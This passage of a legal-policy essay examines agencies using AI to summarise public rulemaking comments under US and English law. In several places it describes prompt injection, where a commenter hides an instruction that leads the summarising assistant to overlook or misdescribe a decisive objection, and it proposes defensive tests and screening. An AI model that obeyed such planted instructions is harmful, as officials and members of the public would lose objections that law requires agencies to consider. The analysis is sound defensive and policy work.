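The Act also requires courts to take account of "prejudicial error", so a mistake that made no difference isn't enough to defeat a rule. If a court finds a serious error, it can cancel the rule or leave it in force while the agency reconsiders it. The choice depends on how serious the error is and how much disruption cancellation would cause. The agency may then answer the objection about frost and adopt the same rule again, after a delay that could last a year or more.

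These consequences affect who would want to hide an objection. A company that supports the valve rule gains little by suppressing the frost tests if the manufacturer then gets the rule struck down. An opponent of the rule could, in theory, file a strong objection under its own name, send an anonymous comment that makes the assistant overlook that objection, and then sue because the agency didn't answer it. A judge who learned of this would have little sympathy for the opponent, but the agency would have trouble proving who sent the anonymous comment, and an honest challenger could still raise the same objection.

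### Comments are not votes

The false tally usually does no legal harm because the number of comments for or against a rule doesn't determine the outcome. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), the Administrative Conference's main advice on large dockets, leaves open how much weight agencies should give to numbers. But three of the Conference's senior fellows added separate statements rejecting the idea that rulemaking is a plebiscite.

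Richard Pierce argues that agencies should never consider the number of comments, because it isn't a reliable measure of public opinion and because the belief that it counts drives people to send millions of form letters. Randolph May, who had commented in every net neutrality proceeding for fifteen years, adds that the volume of comments in 2017 made it nearly impossible to search the docket for ones with useful information.

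Nina Mendelson thinks that ordinary people's views can be relevant even when they supply no data, depending on the statute. The Bureau of Land Management must weigh scenery and recreation against mining and logging, so what people value is part of its judgement, whereas public affection for an animal has no bearing on whether it is endangered. She also recalls that the Coast Guard planned zones for live-fire practice on the Great Lakes, then abandoned them after public resistance that it could have discovered by seriously seeking comments. She would treat a very large response as a "yellow flag", a reason to contact the affected communities and find out what worries them.

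Mendelson's view fits the Act better, since the Act allows the public to submit "views" as well as data. Her view also gives a false tally some importance, because it could mislead the agency about something it may properly weigh. Her remedy provides some protection, because officials who follow up a surge of comments by talking to the people concerned have a good chance of discovering that many of them never wrote.

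A wrong tally can also do damage indirectly, because an official who believes 95% of commenters support the valve has less reason to look for the comment from someone who tested it in the cold.

### The case for judging only the final reasons

Lawyers disagree about whether it matters how an agency read its comments if the final rule answers them. Jones and Ünel, of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, argue that it mostly doesn't. Their article, *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, was written for a February 2026 symposium on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. They point out that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't stop agencies from using software to gather and summarize material, and that agencies already use computer models to set standards. If the final rule is supported by evidence, answers significant comments and gives coherent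 reasons, they think a court is unlikely to examine how the agency used AI. If the rule ignores a major concern, the court will strike it down whether or not AI was involved.

They also doubt that the old process was as thoughtful as critics of AI imply. Agencies essentially finish many rules before they ask for comments, then use the final text to protect the rule from lawsuits. Industry and interest groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for those lawsuits. When a docket is very large, agencies frequently hire contractors to read and summarize it, so officials relied on other people's summaries long before AI. The *Morgan* rulings also support this position, because they allow subordinates to sift evidence, and they discourage courts from questioning officials about how they studied it.

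This approach deals well with the manufacturer's missing comment. It gives the agency a strong reason to look for every serious objection, whatever tools it uses, and no one has to understand the assistant or find the embedded instruction.

Judicial review works less well if nobody with a lawyer notices that the agency left an objection unanswered. Challengers can usually rely on objections that other people raised, so a trade association could use its own AI to search the docket for points the agency didn't answer. But an objection that matters only to tenants or farm workers may have no such group to raise it in court, and the rule would stand.

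The comparison with contractors is also limited. A tired contractor might overlook an important comment, but another commenter couldn't make him overlook it by writing him an instruction, as they might with an AI.

Jones and Ünel see legal risks in AI and advise agencies to understand their tools. They consider a model trained on data from the agency safer than a public chatbot, because the agency can check what went into it. This is sensible for a model that proposes standards, but checking the training data offers little protection when the model processes comments, because those come from the public, including anyone who wants to manipulate it.

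### The case for human attention

Ascher and Lewis, of the legal policy group Governing for Impact, argue from the same Act that people at the agency must do some of the thinking. Their paper for the same symposium is *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. The Act permits a rule only after "consideration" of the comments, and they believe Congress expected officials to reason through the problem. In their view, an official who approves AI output without examining it has given up the duty to deliberate, even if the output reads well.

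Ascher and Lewis's most useful authority is a remark by the D.C. Circuit that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. Successful manipulation produces something close to such a summary. They admit that the limits of this rule are far from clear. The court wrote "may" and didn't define "severely". Leaving out one decisive objection might qualify, but putting a few hundred comments under the wrong theme probably wouldn't.

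A second argument comes from the rulings on computer models. An agency that bases a rule on a model has to explain its assumptions and methods and defend them if challenged. By analogy, an agency that relies on a language model should explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output, and why it considers the results reliable. The analogy is strong if the agency uses AI output as evidence, for instance by stating that 80% of small businesses objected to the cost. It is weaker if the language model only helps staff find comments that they then read, because the agency isn't asking anyone to trust the model's output.

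Ascher and Lewis were thinking of an extreme plan that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, proposed in 2025: using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. A person would have had 12 minutes to review each proposal and a hundredth of a second for each comment. At that rate, reviewing the roughly 165,000 comments on the federal grants rule would have taken less than half an hour. Reading them at one minute each would take 2,750 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. That is expensive, but a federal department could afford it for an important rule.

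Ascher and Lewis accept that real human involvement would change their analysis, but they don't say how much is enough. So they probably agree with Jones and Ünel about an office where the assistant sorts the comments and staff read the substantive ones. The two pairs disagree about an office where staff read almost nothing and still publish a rule that looks good.

### Replies that nobody thought about

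Aida explains in *Ticking the Boxes* why a rule that looks good might not ensure that officials consider public comments. Courts treat written replies as evidence that officials engaged with the comments, which made sense when a person had to understand an objection to answer it. An AI can now write detailed, individual replies to thousands of comments that no official has read in full, so officials would appear more responsive than before while giving the comments less thought.

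She acknowledges that human officials can also be attached to their proposals. But writing a defence of a proposal sometimes makes a person see what is wrong with it, and a junior employee whose manager tells her to rebut a comment may develop doubts. An AI told to "rebut and reject all critical comments" will probably just do so.

Her argument shows a weakness in judging only the final reasons. Suppose the assistant reads the manufacturer's test results but, because of a planted passage, describes them as a general complaint about reliability. A drafting tool then adds a paragraph to the final rule about the valve's excellent reliability record, which looks like an answer. A careful judge who compares it with the original comment will see that it doesn't mention frost, but this is harder than noticing that the agency didn't respond at all, and judges normally give agencies some leeway on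 technical questions.

Officials can also manipulate a summary themselves. Jonathan Walter, a civil rights lawyer, told a panel that officials could easily instruct an AI to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender, according to Government Executive. The effect on the final rule could look the same as that of an outsider's embedded instruction or a simple mistake, and only the prompts and the original comments would show the cause.

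### Can an agency check the summary?

Human attention helps only if staff can find out what the AI missed. Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay published by Harvard, proposes that agencies shouldn't use AI where checking its work would take as much effort as doing it. A lawyer can easily check an AI's description of one court case, but not its claim that a rule is consistent with every relevant case. Ascher isn't sure which of these a comment summary resembles, because the only complete check may be to read all the comments.

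Skerry is more pessimistic, arguing that checking an AI-built rulemaking record, including for omissions, would probably take longer than having experts build it from the start. Public Citizen therefore opposes AI at every stage of rulemaking, and treats human verification and disclosure as ways to limit the harm. Her argument is more convincing for a record that AI assembles from outside sources than for a docket, where the comments are a fixed set and software can confirm that each one was processed.

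Ascher's Harvard essay suggests two tests. An agency could run the tool on an old docket and compare the result with the analysis its staff made at the time, or it could take a sample of new comments that its staff consider significant and check whether the summary covers them. These tests would reveal a bad tool, but they cannot show that a particular summary is complete. A tool that covered all 100 significant comments in a test could still miss as many as 30 in a docket with 1,000 of them, and missing one could be enough for the agency to lose in court.

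Old dockets also contain few, if any, embedded instructions, so a tool could pass the first test and still be easy to manipulate. An agency would need to add comments containing such instructions to the test. For a live rule, it could have the assistant examine each comment separately and list any data, legal argument or technical claim it contains, then have staff read every comment with a listed item. Examining comments separately would also keep instructions in one comment from affecting how the assistant handles the others.

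### What agencies should disclose

Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, bases the argument for disclosure on rulings that require agencies to reveal the critical facts and assumptions behind a proposed rule, so the argument doesn't depend on whether courts require human attention. He concedes that this duty may not cover every use of AI. Congress already makes agencies publish inventories of their AI tools, but a commenter can't learn from an inventory entry what happened to her comment.

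Ascher's organization also pressed for an answer by filing a comment on a proposed rule about federal employment. The comment asked whether the agency had used AI and, if so, which product and prompts it used, what the outputs were, and how it checked their quality. Ascher argues that because agencies have to respond to significant comments, they probably owe a reasoned reply to one that makes a legal case for disclosure. To address manipulation, a commenter should also ask whether the agency screened comments for embedded instructions and how many it found.

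Jones and Ünel also favour disclosure, although they expect courts to focus on the final rule. They would let the public comment on the choice of model and on how the agency manages its risks. In *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2025), the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese said that the need for transparency grows as AI gets closer to major policy decisions. He was speaking just after EPA announced that it might use AI to help read and answer comments on some rules.

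An agency can name the model and describe the process when it proposes a rule, but release the prompts and outputs only with the final rule, to avoid helping attackers tailor their instructions. The prompts would still give attackers hints for the next rulemaking, so the agency shouldn't rely on keeping them secret.

Some critics doubt that disclosure would reveal much, because nobody can fully explain how a language model reaches a result. Hans van Oostrom, an AI specialist at the University of Florida, made that point to Lee. The objection is serious when a model chooses a pollution limit, but it matters less when one summarizes comments, because anyone with the original and the summary can see what is missing without knowing why the model left it out.

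### How a challenger could prove it

A challenger who wants to show that an agency never considered the comments, not just that it left one unanswered, needs evidence from inside the agency, which is hard to get. Courts normally review a rule on the administrative record, the material the agency had before it, and agencies usually leave internal deliberations out. In 1974, the D.C. Circuit let EPA withhold staff summaries of the evidence from a hearing about the pesticide DDT because selecting the facts was itself part of the agency's deliberation. An agency could make the same argument about an AI summary. The challenger could reply that a model's selection doesn't reveal any official's thinking. That seems the better view, but a court might not agree.

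Such evidence can matter in court, as a ruling on cancelled grants shows. In 2025, DOGE staff helped terminate more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million. One staff member had given ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), without defining the term. ChatGPT said that a whaling museum's exhibit and the preservation of old Boston Pops concert recordings did, among other projects. A judge ruled against the government on 7 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026).

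In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination, because DOGE chose the tool, wrote the prompt and adopted the answers. The government couldn't name any grant that staff had kept because they disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning. By the same logic, an agency couldn't excuse an unanswered comment by blaming its AI assistant or the person who manipulated it.

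The ruling gives only indirect guidance on public comments because McMahon ruled on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of legal authority. As a trial court decision, it also doesn't bind other judges. The plaintiffs had evidence that challengers to a rule seldom get: internal emails, the prompt, the spreadsheets of ChatGPT's answers, and sworn testimony from the people who used them. In an ordinary rulemaking case, a judge would allow testimony from officials only if there were strong signs of bad faith.

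Freedom-of-information requests are another route, though a slow one. The student advocacy group Student Defense sued the Education Department in October 2025 for records showing whether and how it used AI to analyse comments, and who supplies the systems (*Complaint*, 2025). The group sued again in June 2026 because the department had not answered newer requests, two of them about AI in rulemaking, according to Student Defense (2026). A third suit, by Democracy Forward, seeks records about SweetREX, a tool that DOGE associates built to speed up deregulation. Skerry listed that suit as unresolved in May 2026. All three suits concern access to records, not whether an agency may let AI read comments.

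Proving manipulation could be easier than proving how officials worked, because most comments are public. If the agency posts the original attachments, a challenger can download them and check for hidden text, as 404 Media did with the Connecticut court filings. If the agency posts only extracted text or one example from a group of similar comments, it should keep the unposted originals and let people request them.

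Good records also help the agency. If it is accused of not reading the comments, it can answer with the summary, the log of comments that staff opened, and the notes they made. Without these records, it can only ask the court to take its word.

### What the Administrative Conference recommends

ACUS's 2021 recommendation deals mainly with how agencies handle comments, not with how much officials must read. For mass comments, it advises agencies to use software that groups identical texts, to let organizers submit one comment with many signatures, and to include duplicates in any total they report. An agency may post a single example of identical comments if it explains what it did.

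This advice saves a lot of reading, but grouping can hide an objection. A person may copy a group's letter and add a paragraph about her own failed valve. If the software treats near-identical letters as one, staff could miss her paragraph. The recommendation's suggested solution is to separate out the text that differs and post it.

The Conference advises agencies to let people report comments falsely submitted in their names and ask for removal. If the agency relies on such a comment, it should keep an anonymized version in the docket and acknowledge the false attribution in the final rule. This makes sense because a test result can be correct even if the comment containing it is falsely attributed. An agency that finds a serious technical point in such a comment would be wise to check and answer it.

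The advice on computer-generated comments is outdated. The Conference defined them as comments whose substance comes from software rather than a human, and advised agencies to flag them or store them separately where feasible. In 2021 that mostly meant bulk text from simple programs. Today the definition could cover a comment that a shopkeeper drafted with a chatbot and then checked. The recommendation also predates the use of chatbots to summarize dockets and gives no advice about instructions hidden in comments.

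The Conference has begun to update it. In April 2026, it invited consultants to study how agencies process public comments, including their use of contractors and AI. Members would consider the result in December 2027 or June 2028, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Feds Adopt Tips to Make Bureaucracy Slightly Less Clunky* reports that the Conference has since asked the public for comments on the same subject. Agencies will probably have used AI tools for several years before they get formal advice on them.

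In June 2026, the Conference also adopted a recommendation on writing the explanations that accompany rules. It covers explaining to the public and the courts how an agency evaluated the record, according to *ACUS adopts recommendations to enhance federal rulemaking emphasizing interagency communication and transparency*. An agency could describe in that explanation what its AI assistant did and what staff read.

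### Consultation in England

England has no general statute like the Administrative Procedure Act. A public body must consult if a particular law requires it, if it has promised to or has regularly done so, or, occasionally, if deciding without consultation would be very unfair. Once it consults, it must do so properly, even if it had no duty to consult.

The test for that comes from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent, and the UK Supreme Court endorsed it in 2014. Under the four Gunning principles, named after the claimant, a public body must:

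- consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage
- give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently
- allow enough time
- conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides

The last principle is the closest to the American duty, but English public bodies don't have a general duty to answer every significant comment, so leaving one unanswered isn't enough to make a decision unlawful. The court looks at whether the decision-maker approached the responses with an open mind and understood what mattered in them. A minister may rely on a summary, but under the kava-kava ruling she can't claim to have considered a point that only her officials knew about. The same would apply to a point that only the software processed.

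In its official record for Consult, DSIT mentions legal concerns about using AI while ensuring that all responses are "appropriately read and considered", and says the team was working on these concerns with lawyers and other departments. The wording doesn't settle whether a response counts as read if only a model has read it. English law probably doesn't require an official to read every response, since ministers may use summaries, but the summary must be fair. A department would have trouble defending a summary that left out the strongest argument against its plan.

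Some of Consult's design would help in court. DSIT describes Consult's output as a first stage that analysts must examine further, especially where themes are ambiguous. A department could strengthen its position by having officials read every response that fits no theme and every one that the software flags as containing detailed evidence. It should also tell people in the consultation document that AI will sort their answers. If it promises that officials will read every response, it may have to keep that promise.

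In England, a public body whose decision is challenged in court has a duty of candour, which means it must explain frankly how it reached the decision. A department that relied on an AI summary would probably have to disclose that if the claim concerned how it considered the responses. In the United States, a challenger may have to spend years on information requests to learn the same thing.

Challengers in England have a harder time getting a decision overturned. Since 2015, courts have had to refuse a remedy if the outcome would very likely have been much the same without the error, unless an exceptional public interest justifies granting one. If a manipulated summary hid a minor objection to a policy the government was determined to adopt, the claimant could prove the error and still get no remedy. Hiding test results like the valve manufacturer's would be much more serious, because a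 minister who knew about them might well have changed the policy.

The duty of conscientious consideration also applies when a department excludes responses it believes are fake. In the 2023 vaping consultation, the flagged responses contained only multiple-choice answers, so excluding them could not remove any arguments from consideration. With free-text responses, a filter could discard a real person's unusual point along with thousands of fakes. Before a department excludes a batch, officials should search it for arguments that appear nowhere else and consider those on their merits.
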